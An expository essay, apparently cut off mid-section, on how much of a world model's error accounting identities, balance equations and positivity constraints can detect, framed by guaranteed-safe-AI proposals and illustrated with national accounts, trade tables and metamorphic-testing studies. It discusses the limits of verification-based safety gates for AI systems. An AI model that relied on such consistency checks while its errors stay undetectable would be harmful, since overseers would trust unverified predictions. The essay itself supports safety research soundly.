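# How much of a model's error structural constraints leave untested in economics, social science and biology

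## Structural constraints and the errors they can detect

A world model predicts what would happen in some part of the world if someone took a given action. Central banks use such models to estimate how a rise in interest rates would affect output, and epidemiologists use them to estimate how many people would fall ill if schools stayed open. Researchers write some world models by hand, as systems of equations, and fit others to data, often as neural networks. Both kinds can be wrong, and usually nobody can check the prediction in time, because the action hasn't happened yet or, if someone has rejected it, never will.

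Some errors show up without that comparison. Suppose a model predicts that a country of 10 million people will have 200,000 births, 100,000 deaths, no migration and 10.5 million inhabitants a year later. These figures can't all be right, whatever the true figures turn out to be. A structural constraint is a condition that every correct prediction must meet and that anyone can check without knowing the correct prediction. Economics, social science and biology have many such constraints. People disagree about how much of a model's error they could ever reveal, and the disagreement matters in practice where an AI system would act based on a model.

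### Why some AI safety proposals need a world model

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, proposed a family of safety methods with three components. A world model describes mathematically how an AI system affects its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that, according to the model, the system meets the specification, or bounds the probability that it fails to. Without a world model, a verifier can only establish facts about the system's outputs, but harm depends on the effects of those outputs. For example, a verifier could prove that a program never recommends more than 500 milligrams of a drug, but it would need a model relating dose to survival to prove that patients survive.

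The guarantee therefore holds relative to the model. Dalrymple and colleagues deal with this partly by asking for models that represent their own uncertainty. In their simplest example, the model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step. A policy that provably satisfies the specification in the model should then satisfy it in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ over n steps. If ε is 0.001, this lower bound falls to about 37% after 1,000 steps. Using the formula also requires knowing ε, which is harder in some fields than in others. Engineers can write adequate models by hand for aircraft controllers. Dalrymple and colleagues think this may be impossible for AI systems that deal directly with the world economy or with sensitive ecosystems. In that case the model would have to come from machine learning, and many learning methods make confident but wrong predictions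 in novel situations.

The idea still has supporters. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists "world models with formal guarantees" among its research directions, and *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) argues for agents that learn models that can be formally analysed. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) built a funding programme around the idea. According to ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), the programme has since dropped its plan to fund specialised AI systems and is focusing on a general toolkit for mathematical assurance. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's thesis as of May 2026, Ammann names epidemiology, ecology and macroeconomics as possible applications and says that such fields may require "shifting the verification target from correctness to consistency".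 Structural constraints test consistency. How much the shift would weaken verification depends on how much error a consistent model can still contain.

Errors also do more damage here than in ordinary forecasting, because a person or program uses the model to choose actions. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes the mechanism. A planner compares the predicted outcomes of many candidate actions and takes the best, so it tends to favour actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically. In the survey's hypothetical example, a robot's model has lost track of a hidden obstacle and predicts a clear path. The planner chooses that path, and the robot may have no time left to stop. An exploitable error is one that makes a bad action look good to whoever uses the model to choose actions. Accuracy on past data is weak protection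 against such errors. As *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* (Zou, 2026) points out, predicting what is likely to happen differs from working out what would happen if somebody deliberately changed the conditions.

### Identities, balances and positivity

An identity is an equation that is true by definition. For example, total spending in an economy equals the sum of its parts. Natural increase in a population equals births minus deaths. An animal's total body water equals the water inside its cells plus the water outside them.

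A balance constraint is an equation saying that what enters a stock, less what leaves it, equals its change. The economic examples come from the System of National Accounts, the international standard for measuring economies. In the United Nations' *Chapter 1* of its 2025 edition, the change in a country's net worth between two dates equals the sum of four items: saving, net capital transfers from abroad, gains or losses from price changes, and other changes in the volume of assets and liabilities. For populations, Di Zio, Fortini and Zardetto (2018), in *Reconciling Estimates of Demographic Stocks and Flows through Balancing Methods*, use the demographic balancing equation

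P(t+1) = P(t) + N + M,

where P is the population, N is natural increase and M is immigration minus emigration. A biological counterpart is the amount of a drug in the body, which rises by what the body absorbs and falls by what it breaks down or excretes.

A positivity constraint requires that a quantity not be negative. Examples are the stock of grain in a warehouse, the number of people who moved from one province to another, and the concentration of glucose in blood. Most prices also qualify, but wholesale electricity prices do not, because they sometimes fall below zero and a structural constraint must hold for every true value. Some constraints fit none of these kinds. Di Zio and colleagues mention one that arises when statisticians split a population by age. People cannot get younger, so every flow from an older age class to a younger one must be zero.

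The residual is the amount by which a prediction breaks a constraint, and it is zero when the constraint holds. For an equation, it is the difference between the two sides. For a positivity constraint, it is how far the predicted value falls below zero.

### A four-number economy

Take an economy without foreign trade, in which consumption, investment and government spending add up to total income. Under some policy the true figures for next year are 60, 20, 20 and 100. The residual of a prediction is consumption plus investment plus government spending, minus income. Here are three wrong predictions beside the truth:

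| Consumption, investment, government spending, income | Error | Residual |
|---|---|---|
| (60, 20, 20, 100), the truth | (0, 0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| (66, 20, 20, 100) | (6, 0, 0, 0) | 6 |
| (70, 10, 20, 100) | (10, −10, 0, 0) | 0 |
| (72, 24, 24, 120) | (12, 4, 4, 20) | 0 |

The prediction (66, 20, 20, 100) breaks the identity. The prediction (70, 10, 20, 100) moves 10 units from investment to consumption and satisfies it. So does (72, 24, 24, 120), which overstates every figure by a fifth. Measured as the square root of the sum of its squared components, the size of the error is 6 in the first prediction, about 14 in the second and 24 in the third, so the check detects only the smallest error.

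The error space is the set of all possible differences between a model's predictions and the truth, which here is all lists of four numbers. The null space is the set of errors that leave every linear equality constraint satisfied. Here, those are the errors whose first three entries add up to the fourth, such as (10, −10, 0, 0) and (12, 4, 4, 20).

Most errors lie neither wholly inside the null space nor wholly outside it. One can split any of them into a detectable part, which changes some residual, and an undetectable part, which changes none. The usual way is to take as the detectable part the smallest error that would leave the same residual. For (6, 0, 0, 0) that is (1.5, 1.5, 1.5, −1.5), and the undetectable part is what remains, (4.5, −1.5, −1.5, 1.5). The squares of the whole error add up to 36, those of the detectable part to 9. Even in the prediction that fails the check, then,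 three quarters of the squared error lies in a part that the check does not measure. One consequence is that the residual cannot point to the mistake. A residual of 6 would also appear if the model had put investment at 26, or income at 94. (The split depends on how one weighs an error in one quantity against an error in another; the null space does not.)

Positivity adds little in this example because every number in the table is positive. It would rule out (−5, 85, 20, 100), which satisfies the identity, but a model's consumption figure is negative only if it is more than 60 units too low.

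Whether an undetectable error does harm depends on how someone uses the model. If a finance ministry wants to adopt the policy only if consumption would reach 65, the prediction (70, 10, 20, 100) leads it to adopt a policy that delivers 60, so the error is exploitable. The same prediction would not harm a ministry that looked only at total income. The prediction (72, 24, 24, 120) would mislead anyone who needs the level of income, but it gives the government's share of income correctly, at 20%.

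Official statistics contain a full-scale version of this identity. One person's spending is another person's income, so gross domestic product, which American statisticians measure from spending, should equal gross domestic income, which they measure from earnings. Kurt Lunsford compared the two in the Cleveland Fed's *The Discrepancy Between Expenditure- and Income-Side Estimates of US Output* (2023). For the first quarter of 2022, the income measure was initially 3.4% larger, so at least one measure was wrong, but the gap could not identify which. Three months later, revisions had cut the gap to 1.1%. That was unusual. From 1995 to 2022, revisions did not materially shrink the gap on average, and the size of the first gap did not help predict the size of the later one. As of April 2026, the annual figures in FRED's *Statistical discrepancy as a percentage of GDP*, a series from the Federal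 Reserve Bank of St. Louis, were 0.0 for 2022, 1.2 for 2023 and 0.7 for 2025. The zero for 2022 means that the two measures agree, but they would also agree if both missed the same activity and were too low.

### Checked constraints and built-in constraints

Comparing the four numbers, or the two measures of output, can reveal an error only if they could have disagreed. Often they could not, because the constraint was built in. A model satisfies a built-in constraint by construction, whatever its other errors, so checking it tests nothing.

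Migration is difficult to measure, so demographers often calculate it as the population change left over after accounting for births and deaths. Washington State's Office of Financial Management does this in *Components of population change*. Clark County grew from 345,238 people in 2000 to an estimated 425,363 in 2010, a rise of 80,125. Births exceeded deaths by 29,738. The office counts the remaining 50,387 people as net migration, so the balancing equation holds exactly. It would still hold if the 2010 estimate were 5,000 too high, because the migration figure would also be 5,000 too high. It would also hold if the office had used another county's births by mistake, because the migration figure would change to offset the error.

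Much of the national accounts works in a similar way. Accountants close each account with a balancing item, which the United Nations standard defines as the difference between the two sides. Saving, for instance, is disposable income minus consumption, so the account balances even if either figure is wrong. Other parts of the accounts can reveal errors. *Overview of the Blue Book* (2025), which introduces the UK accounts, explains that the Office for National Statistics calculates each sector's net lending twice, once from saving and investment and once from financial transactions. The two figures should be identical, but in practice they differ, and the office publishes the difference.

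Statisticians can also adjust their estimates to satisfy a constraint, rather than only checking whether they do. Di Zio and colleagues start from separate estimates of populations, births, deaths and migration, which break the balancing equation because each has its own errors. They then find the closest figures that satisfy the equation everywhere, letting the less reliable estimates change more. In simulations on 20 Italian regions, the adjustment removed at least 98% of the bias in the population counts and reduced their mean squared error to about 1% of its original level. The simulations treated the starting populations and the natural increase as exactly known, so these correct figures could be used to correct the others. After the adjustment, though, every residual is zero whether or not the starting populations were right, so only the residuals from before the adjustment can provide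 evidence of error.

Designers of learned models face the same choice. *Physics-Informed Machine Learning in Prognostics and Health Management* (Braun, Raible and Huber, 2026), a review of methods for predicting faults in industrial machines, distinguishes hard constraints from soft ones. A hard constraint restricts the model to functions that obey the rule, while a soft constraint only steers training towards them, for example by penalising violations. Violations remain possible under a soft constraint, so a check can still detect them, but a small residual on the training data is weak evidence because the model was trained to make it small.

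A hard constraint can remove the residual without correcting the error, as the four-number economy shows. If a model predicts the three kinds of spending and computes income as their sum, the same mistake about consumption, 66 instead of 60, produces (66, 20, 20, 106). The residual falls from 6 to 0, but the consumption figure is no better, and the income figure, previously right, is now wrong by 6. In other cases building in the identity can improve the prediction, as the Italian adjustment did, but in every case the identity no longer provides evidence about the model.

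The same distinction applies to adversarial falsification, a deliberate search for inputs on which a model's predictions break a known constraint. The result could serve as a safety gate, a test that a model or system must pass before anyone may rely on it. If the constraint is built into the model, the search will find no violations however long it runs. If it is not built in, finding no violations still does not rule out errors in the null space.

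### What "what fraction?" can mean

The fraction of a model's error that the constraints can reveal can be defined in at least three ways, and the small example gives a different answer for each. The first is the share of the independent ways a prediction could be wrong that change a residual. With one equation and four numbers, that share is one in four. The second is the share of a particular model's actual error that lies in the detectable part. This is a quarter of the squared error for (66, 20, 20, 100) and zero for the other two predictions. With the same equation, it would be far higher for a model whose mistakes were mostly sums that fail to add up. The third is the share of harmful errors, those that would lead somebody to a bad action, that produce a violation. For the ministry that wants consumption of 65, both (66, 20, 20, 100) and (70, 10, 20, 100) are harmful errors, but the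 identity catches only the first, so the share depends on how often the model makes each.

There are three views on how much of a model's error structural constraints can detect. The first is that they detect almost none, because a realistic model predicts far more quantities than there are independent equations relating them. The second is that they detect most of it, because the errors models make in practice are not spread evenly over the error space and tend to make accounts fail to balance or values fall outside their bounds. The third is that the share cannot be assigned a value until someone specifies the decision the model will inform, since an error that no constraint can detect may ruin one decision and leave another unchanged.

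## The case that most errors go untested

The argument that structural constraints detect almost no error begins with the fact that each independent equation fixes only one combination of the numbers a model predicts. The model can be wrong in any combination that no equation fixes and still satisfy every equation.

### Splitting an error in two

Suppose a model predicts n quantities related by k independent linear equations. Let C be the k × n matrix of the equations' coefficients, and let e be the model's error, the vector of n differences between prediction and truth. The true values satisfy every equation, so the residuals of the predictions equal Ce.

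The matrix P = Cᵀ(CCᵀ)⁻¹C then splits any error into a detectable part, Pe, and an undetectable part, e − Pe. As in the four-number economy, the detectable part is the smallest error that would leave the same residuals. The two parts are perpendicular, so by Pythagoras's theorem their squared sizes add up:

‖e‖² = ‖Pe‖² + ‖e − Pe‖².

In the four-number economy, C is the single row (1, 1, 1, −1), so CCᵀ is 4. The squared size of the detectable part of the error is therefore the squared residual divided by 4, however large the undetectable part is.

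Forecasters use the same geometry when they adjust forecasts that don't add up, such as regional sales that don't sum to the national figure. Panagiotelis, Athanasopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Forecast reconciliation*, treated these adjustments as projections and proved that they improve accuracy if one measures accuracy with a matching notion of distance. Nespoli, Biswas and Medici (2025), in *Geometry of nonlinear forecast reconciliation*, trace the result for linear constraints to Pythagoras's theorem. The adjustment removes the detectable part of the error and leaves the undetectable part unchanged. The forecaster therefore knows that the adjustment reduces the error, but not whether it removes most of the error or a tiny fraction.

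### The expected detectable share

The expected detectable share of error depends on which errors are likely. The simplest assumption is that errors are equally likely in all directions of the n-dimensional error space. One can then rotate the axes so that the first k span the detectable directions. The detectable share of squared error is the sum of the first k squared coordinates divided by the sum of all n. Because all directions are equally likely, each coordinate contributes 1/n of the total on average, so the expected detectable share is k/n.

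Individual errors vary around this average. The dissertation *Approximate Consistency and Prediction Algorithms in Quantum Mechanics*, which uses the same result for a different purpose, gives the variance of the share as k(n − k)/(n²(n/2 + 1)). With one equation and four numbers, the mean is 25% and the standard deviation is also 25 percentage points, so the average poorly predicts the share for any single error. With thousands of numbers, the spread becomes very small.

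Real errors usually have preferred directions. Let Σ be their covariance matrix, which records how large the error in each quantity tends to be and how the errors move together. If the errors average zero, the expected squared error is tr(Σ), the sum of the matrix's diagonal entries, and the expected squared size of the detectable part is tr(PΣ). The detectable share of expected squared error is therefore

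tr(PΣ) / tr(Σ),

which reduces to k/n when all the errors have the same variance and none are correlated. *Optimal Forecast Reconciliation with Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) uses a similar decomposition to separate the sources of variation in forecasts.

In the four-number economy, the share depends heavily on how the errors are correlated. If all four errors have the same variance and are uncorrelated, the share is 25%. If the three spending errors have a correlation of 0.8 with each other and none with the income error, the share rises to 55%, because the model tends to overestimate or underestimate spending as a whole without a matching error in income. If the income error also has a correlation of 0.8 with each spending error, the share returns to 25%. If the only correlation is −0.8 between the consumption and investment errors, as might happen in a model that gets total spending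 about right but divides it badly, the share falls to 15%.

### A table of trade between 57 sectors

The count is more persuasive for a larger model. For example, a table might show how much each of 57 sectors of an economy sells to each sector, including itself. With sellers as rows and buyers as columns, the table has 57 × 57 = 3,249 cells. Suppose a model predicts the cells, and statisticians already know each sector's total sales and total purchases.

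The totals provide 114 equations, but only 113 are independent. Every sale is also a purchase, so the row totals and the column totals have the same sum, and any 113 of the equations imply the last. That leaves 3,249 − 113 = 3,136 directions in which the model can be wrong without changing any total, or about 96.5% of all directions. In general, a table with p rows and q columns has p + q − 1 independent constraints and (p − 1)(q − 1) free directions (De Loera and Kim, 2013, *Combinatorics and Geometry of Transportation Polytopes*).

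The simplest undetectable error involves four cells. Suppose the model overstates steel sales to carmakers by 10, understates steel sales to builders by 10, and makes the opposite mistakes for timber. Steel and timber each have the right total sales, and carmakers and builders each have the right total purchases. But a government that used the table to decide which industry to protect from a steel shortage could easily protect the wrong one.

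Statistical offices sometimes rely on the fact that many different tables can have the same totals. De Loera and Kim describe the problem of publishing a table's totals while keeping its cells confidential, where the worry is what a "data thief" could work out from the totals. Publishing them is reasonably safe when many tables fit, but then many wrong tables would also pass if a model were checked only against those totals.

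The 3.5% figure for the detectable share also holds under a weaker assumption than the one behind k/n. The matrix P gives every cell in this table the same weight, so the detectable share of expected squared error is exactly 113/3,249 whenever the cell errors average zero and are uncorrelated, even if some are a thousand times larger than others. If errors are equally likely in all directions, the variance formula implies that about 95% of them will have a detectable share between 2.6% and 4.4%.

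A small share doesn't mean that the check finds nothing. Suppose the model's only mistake is to overstate one cell by 57. One row total and one column total will be off by 57, and a statistician would see at once that something was wrong. The squared error is 57² = 3,249, however, and the detectable part accounts for only 113 of it. The smallest adjustment that restored the totals would leave the cell overstated by about 55. (Whether a check flags smaller mistakes depends on the tolerance it allows, which is an important argument for the opposing view.)

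The untested share of directions rises as a table gets more detailed, because the number of cells grows with the square of the number of sectors, n, while the number of totals grows only in proportion to n. The share is (n − 1)²/n².

| Sectors | Cells | Independent constraints | Untested share of directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 25% |
| 10 | 100 | 19 | 81% |
| 57 | 3,249 | 113 | 96.5% |
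| 200 | 40,000 | 399 | 99.0% |

Even if the statisticians also had a completely accurate version of the table with the 57 sectors grouped into ten, the tested share would rise only from 3.5% to 6%. The grouped table would add 81 independent constraints, for a total of 194. The share changes little if the model also has to predict the totals. There are then 3,363 quantities and 114 independent equations, so the tested share is 3.4%, and a model that doubled every number would also pass. Economic theory might supply further equations, but a theorem on market demand limits how many.

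### Popper's measure of testability

In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, first published in German in 1934, the philosopher Karl Popper proposed using dimension to compare how easily observations could refute different theories. A theory has dimension d if no set of d observations of a given kind can contradict it but some set of d + 1 can.

The hypothesis that planets move in circles has dimension three, because refuting it takes at least four observed positions. The ellipse hypothesis has dimension five and takes at least six. Theories of lower dimension are easier to refute, and Popper thought that Kepler owed some of his success to starting with circles, because that hypothesis failed clearly enough for him to move on.

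Popper also connected dimension with the number of free parameters, and for curves such as circles and ellipses the two descriptions agree. In the trade table they differ. One can fill in 3,136 cells freely before the totals determine the rest, so by a count of free parameters the totals are a very weak theory of the table. But the 57 cells of a single row are enough to contradict that row's total, so by the definition in terms of observations the dimension is only 56 (if cells may be negative). The lower number is relevant to somebody who can observe a whole row and wants to test whether its total is right, while the higher number is relevant to somebody who trusts the totals and wants to know whether 3,249 predictions are right.

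### Why positivity adds little

The count so far has covered only equations. Positivity constraints are inequalities, which don't reduce the number of dimensions. In three-dimensional space, one linear equation leaves a two-dimensional plane, while one linear inequality leaves half of the space, which is still three-dimensional. De Loera and Kim's rule applies to tables whose cells cannot be negative, and these still have (p − 1)(q − 1) free directions as long as every total is positive.

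A positivity constraint catches only underestimates larger than the true quantity, because only those make a prediction negative. Smaller underestimates and all overestimates satisfy it. If a hospital is going to admit 400 patients next week, forecasts of 1 and 4,000 both satisfy the constraint.

Positivity is more useful when combined with totals. If no cell may be negative, then no cell can be larger than the total of its row or column. De Loera and Kim's small example has three rows with totals of 5, 5 and 1, so any cell in the last row must lie between 0 and 1. Similar restrictions apply to rare diseases or small migration flows, where the relevant total is small. In a large table the bounds are usually loose. If every cell of the 57-sector table were truly 100, every total would be 5,700. A model could predict 5,700 for one cell, zero for the other cells in its row and column, and about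 102 everywhere else. Every total would be right and no cell would be negative, but one prediction would be 57 times the true value.

### Built-in constraints leave everything untested

These shares assume that the model could have broken the equations. If all k constraints are built into the model, the error always lies in the null space, so tr(PΣ) is zero and the untested share is 100%. For example, rescaling a predicted trade table until its rows and columns match the known totals raises the untested share from 96.5% to 100%.

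Learned models can have this property too. *Learning Physical Models that Can Respect Conservation Laws* (Hansen, Maddix and colleagues, 2023) describes a two-step method. First, a model such as a neural network predicts a quantity at many points, for example the density of a fluid, and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. The second step shifts the predictions so that the total mass is correct, changing the more uncertain ones by more. In the strict version, the total is exactly right whatever the network predicted. Hansen and colleagues prove that the shift brings the prediction closer to the truth, as measured by a distance that depends on the estimated uncertainties.

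A model can also satisfy positivity by construction. For example, a model that predicts the logarithm of a population and then converts it back can never produce a negative population.

### Undetectable errors can spread

Even the constrained quantities may be wrong in a model that runs over time. Carlberg, Choi and Sargsyan (2017), in *Conservative model reduction for finite-volume models*, studied fast approximations to detailed fluid simulations. The detailed simulation divides space into small cells and tracks what flows between them. Their approximation uses far fewer variables but must conserve quantities such as mass and energy exactly over chosen regions.

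They then derived bounds on the approximation's error relative to the detailed simulation, treating the constrained and unconstrained parts separately. In one of their bounds on the error in the conserved quantities, the only new contribution at each time step comes from error in the null space of the constraints. The mass in a region can therefore be wrong even though the balance for that region holds exactly. The balance only requires the change in mass to match the flows, and the approximation calculates those flows from a partly wrong state.

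The same thing can happen in a population model. Suppose a country has 50 million people under 40 and 50 million older people, and a model estimates 30 million and 70 million, which gives the correct total of 100 million. Each year the younger group has births equal to 4% of its size, and 2% of the older group die, with no other deaths and no migration. The true population grows by 2 million births less 1 million deaths, to 101 million. The model predicts 1.2 million births and 1.4 million deaths, a fall to 99.8 million. Its balancing equation holds in both years, but the error in age structure has caused an error of 1.2 million in the total.

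Carlberg and colleagues' result is an upper bound, so it shows where such errors can come from but not how large they will be. In their test, on gas flowing through a nozzle, models that satisfied the conservation laws exactly had significantly lower errors than models that did not. They also expect the error in the conserved quantities to be small in many cases where nothing is created or destroyed inside the region, because the error then depends only on flows across the boundary. That reasoning does not apply to populations, because births and deaths happen inside the boundary.

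### What the count assumes

In the trade table, 3,136 of the 3,249 directions go untested, regardless of how people measure errors or which errors are common. Turning this count into a share of a model's error requires further assumptions, and the argument is only as strong as those assumptions.

One assumption is that the constraints are linear, but many are not, such as the rule that revenue equals price times quantity. Counting dimensions still works in most such cases. Nespoli and colleagues describe m smooth constraints on n quantities as leaving a curved surface with n − m dimensions. But Pythagoras's theorem no longer applies, so moving a prediction to the nearest point that satisfies the constraints can make it worse. *Forecast reconciliation with non-linear constraints* (2025) guarantees an improvement only if the truth lies within a certain region.

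Nonlinear constraints also weaken the link between violations and mistakes. Nespoli and colleagues show that the best separate predictions of two quantities can break a nonlinear constraint between them. For example, suppose a good will sell either 3 units at a price of 1 or 1 unit at a price of 3, with equal probability. Revenue is 3 in both cases, so price times quantity must equal 3. The average price and average quantity are both 2, so someone who forecasts these averages will get a product of 4 and violate the constraint by 1 without making a mistake.

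Another assumption is the choice of units or weights, which affects how the error splits into detectable and untested parts. *Automobile demand forecasting* (2025) gives an example in which two series are forecast at 1.5 and 5.6, which add up to 7.1, but their sum is forecast at 8.7. With equal weights, the nearest consistent forecast is about (2.03, 6.13, 8.17), so the detectable part of the error is the same size in all three numbers. With weights based on how large the errors usually are and how they move together, the nearest consistent forecast is about (1.72, 6.09, 7.80), which assigns most of the detectable error to the sum. The equation and the residual are the same in both cases. If errors have no preferred direction in some set of units, the expected share in those units is still k/n, but errors with no preferred direction in dollars may have a strong one in percentages.

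Most of the disagreement is about the remaining assumption, that errors have no preferred directions, or at least are uncorrelated. If a model overstates all of a sector's sales by the same amount, all of that error is detectable. Suppose half the variance of each cell's error in the trade table comes from a mistake shared by its entire row, and the other half is independent from cell to cell. The detectable share of expected squared error is then about 52%, rather than 3.5%. A model could easily make a shared mistake like this by misjudging demand for steel in general.

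Someone who thinks that most errors go untested can reply that developers also affect which errors remain. Penalising violations during training, or correcting the mistakes that checks reveal, removes detectable error in particular. Detectable error could then make up less than k/n of the error left in the finished model, even if the original mistakes were easy to detect.

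## The case that constraints detect most errors

An exact equation is hard to satisfy by accident. In the four-number economy, for any given errors in consumption, investment and government spending, only one error in income leaves the residual at zero. If the spending errors are 6, −2 and 3, the income estimate must be exactly 7 too high. A model that estimates income separately would make that error only by coincidence.

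In mathematical terms, the errors that satisfy an exact equation form a set of measure zero. They take up none of the volume of the error space, just as a flat plane takes up none of the volume of a room. If errors come from a probability distribution that spreads over volumes, rather than concentrating on points, lines or surfaces, then the probability that an error lands in the null space is zero. So an error made without regard to the constraint will almost surely break it. This is compatible with the dimension count. The null space of the trade table has 3,136 dimensions, but filling any volume would take all 3,249. (The argument doesn't cover positivity constraints, which are inequalities.)

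The argument's weak point is the phrase "without regard to the constraint", because it excludes constraints built into the model. An epidemic model that only moves people between groups, such as the infected and the recovered, keeps the total population the same even if its transmission rate is twice the true one. Someone who thinks that constraints detect most errors can accept this and reply that many figures come from separate sources, like the two measures of American output. They can also look for other constraints that the model doesn't satisfy automatically.

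### How small an error a check can detect

A residual is only useful if it is large enough to notice. Suppose every cell of the 57-sector trade table is truly 100, and the model's predictions are each off by about 10, independently and in either direction. The size of the error is then 10% of the size of the table. Only 113/3,249 of the squared error is detectable, or 3.5%, but the size of the detectable part depends on the square root of that share:

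10% × √(113/3,249) ≈ 1.9%.

The detectable part is therefore 1.9% of the size of the table. Each row and column total should be 5,700 but is typically off by about 75, or 1.3%. If the check allows each total to be 1% off, any one total has a slightly better than even chance of passing, but the chance that all 57 row totals pass is less than one in a trillion.

Both views therefore follow from the same geometry. Nearly every error leaves some residual, but few leave one that reflects their full size. Which fact matters more depends on what people do after a failed check. If they reject the table and look for the cause, a small residual may be enough. If they make the smallest adjustment that restores the totals, the typical cell error only falls from 10 to about 9.8.

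The size of the errors the check can detect also depends on the tolerance allowed on each total. With a 1% tolerance, the check has an even chance of rejecting a table whose cells are typically off by 2.8%. With a 5% tolerance, the cells would have to be off by about 14% for an even chance of rejection, and the table with 10% errors would fail only about 2% of the time.

Noise in real data often requires a loose tolerance. The two official measures of American output differed by 1.2% of GDP in 2023, so a 1% tolerance would have rejected the official accounts. Forecasts can also vary from run to run, so *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) sets its threshold for a violation at about the equivalent of giving two rival parties a combined 110% chance of winning an election.

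Noise is less of a problem when a constraint relates a model's predictions only to each other. True total spending equals true total income, even when surveys of the two disagree. So a model that predicts both has made an error if its totals differ, even if the error came from its training data. If the model always gives the same answer to the same question, the tolerance only needs to cover rounding.

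### More tests from the same model

The accounting identity should hold for every policy, so people can test a model on many policies, which helps catch errors that appear only occasionally. Suppose a coding mistake makes the figures fail to add up for 1% of policies. A single test will probably miss it, but the probability that tests of 500 randomly chosen policies all miss it is only 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%.

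But repeating the test doesn't change the share of error directions it can detect. Five hundred policies give 2,000 predictions and 500 equations, so the share is still one in four. If the model overstates consumption and understates investment by the same amount under every policy, all 500 tests will pass.

Comparing a model's answers to different questions can detect errors that the accounting identity misses. Suppose an economy of any size would stay that size for the next two years, but a model overstates every figure by a fifth, however far ahead it predicts. If income is 100 now, the model predicts 120 in two years. Its prediction for next year is also 120, and using that as the starting point for another one-year prediction gives 144. The two-year predictions should agree, so the model must be wrong, even though every prediction satisfies the identity.

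The new relation also has some errors that it cannot detect. A model that overstates growth by a fifth every year would predict 144 by both routes and pass. Adding relations generally leaves fewer errors undetected, and those that remain are increasingly the errors of a model that correctly describes some other possible economy.

### Metamorphic testing

Software engineers have used relations of this kind for decades. Scientific programs often lack a way to check whether their output is right, which testers call an oracle. Metamorphic testing checks how a program's outputs change when the tester changes its inputs in a known way. A survey by Segura, Sánchez and colleagues traces the method to a 1998 technical report and gives the example of the sine function. Since sin(x) = sin(π − x), a tester can check that a program gives the same answer for 12 and π − 12 without knowing the correct value.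 One such relation can supply many tests, and *PSALM* (2025), a paper on choosing the inputs, notes that the number may be infinite.

In science, the relations come from knowledge of the subject. *Property Testing for Ocean Models* (2025) proposes changing gravity, water depth and the effect of the Earth's rotation together, so that a distance that controls the flow's behaviour stays the same. That behaviour should then stay the same too, which testers can check even when nobody can solve the equations. *Metamorphic Testing for Clinical ML Models* (2026) uses inequalities, for example that adding ten years to a patient's age should not lower the model's output by more than a set tolerance. If the output is the risk of death, a correct model could break this relation for very young patients, because a newborn is more likely to die than a ten-year-old.

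### Three to six relations against an oracle

The best-known evidence for this optimistic view is an experiment in *How Effectively does Metamorphic Testing Alleviate the Oracle Problem?* (Liu, Kuo and colleagues, 2014). The researchers took five Java programs of 153 to 929 lines, for tasks such as multiplying matrices and packing items into knapsacks, and used software to generate 4,733 faulty copies, each with one small change to the code. Students with three hours of training in metamorphic testing worked alone for up to 90 minutes per program, listing relations that a correct version should satisfy. Together they found 99 distinct valid relations, 16 to 27 per program.

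Liu and colleagues scored the relations by how many faults they found. A score of 0 means they found only as many as crashes reveal, and 1 means they found as many as a tester who can compare every output with the correct program's. Each method used about 1,000 test inputs. The full set of relations for each program scored between 0.96 and 1.18. Scores could exceed 1 because the methods used different inputs. On average, three to six arbitrarily chosen relations were enough to reach 0.9.

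Of the 99 relations, 19 reached 0.9 on their own, but 14 scored below 0.1. Four assessors then grouped the relations they judged similar. Selections drawn from different groups found significantly more faults overall than random selections of the same size, although the improvement was not significant for two of the five programs. The students' relations also exposed three real mistakes in the published code of two programs, which Liu and colleagues had to fix before continuing the experiment.

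Their explanation resembles the measure-zero argument. Suppose a program should compute x³ + 2x, but a mistake makes it compute a different cubic polynomial. The two polynomials can agree for at most three values of x, so one input chosen at random from a million will reveal the mistake with a probability of at least 99.9997%. Liu and colleagues conclude that a program that satisfies several diverse relations is very likely to be correct.

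The analogy is imperfect because the polynomial test compares the program's output with the right answer, while a metamorphic relation only compares outputs with each other. A wrong program can satisfy a relation for every input, as one that returns 2 sin(x) instead of sin(x) does for the relation sin(x) = sin(π − x). Other relations would catch this mistake, but how many wrong programs satisfy every relation depends on the problem.

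There are two more reasons to be cautious about applying the result to world models. First, the score counts a fault as detected if any test reveals it, so it measures the share of faulty programs caught. A program could still contain much more error than its violations show. Second, every faulty copy differed from a correct program by a small coding mistake, whereas an economic model can correctly implement a false theory about how households respond to taxes. Liu and colleagues also expected that more complicated systems might need more relations.

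### Tests on scientific models

Newer work has tested relations on faults closer to scientific mistakes, with weaker results. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A semantic mutation metric for metamorphic relation adequacy in scientific computing programs*, introduced five kinds of fault, including some that broke conservation laws, into 12 small programs. They scored sets of relations from 0 to 1 on a variant of the share of faults caught. The average was 0.275 when the relations matched the kind of fault and 0.061 when they did not. The faults also overlapped by only about 5% with 1,250 faults that a standard tool produced through simple code edits. Success at catching simple edits, like those in the earlier experiment, may therefore be weak evidence that relations catch scientific mistakes.

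These scores don't give a general detection rate either. Each program was under two kilobytes long and returned a single number, so it had fewer quantities to compare than a model of an economy would. Li and colleagues also attribute some of the poor results to the design of their relations and to faults that did not suit the programs. But the gap between 0.275 and 0.061 supports the view that relations mostly catch the kinds of mistake that someone anticipated.

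*HydroTuring* (2026), a set of tests for models of how water moves through a landscape, includes 59 deliberately broken models, each paired with a criterion it must fail. One of them always predicts the average runoff and evaporation for the day of the year, whatever the weather. Its seasonal pattern may look plausible, but the test detects the error by changing the rainfall and finding that the predicted runoff stays the same. Because the developers built each broken model to fail a particular criterion, these cases show that the tests can detect errors, but not how often they would detect unplanned ones.

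Random variation makes some relations harder to test. Covasim, a COVID-19 model that governments used when deciding on policy, simulates individual people and has 64 input parameters and 56 outputs. One test in *Testing Causality in Scientific Modelling Software* (2022) examined the effect of raising the virus's transmissibility on total infections. Chance alone could make one run at the higher setting produce fewer infections than one run at the lower setting, so testers need to compare many runs.

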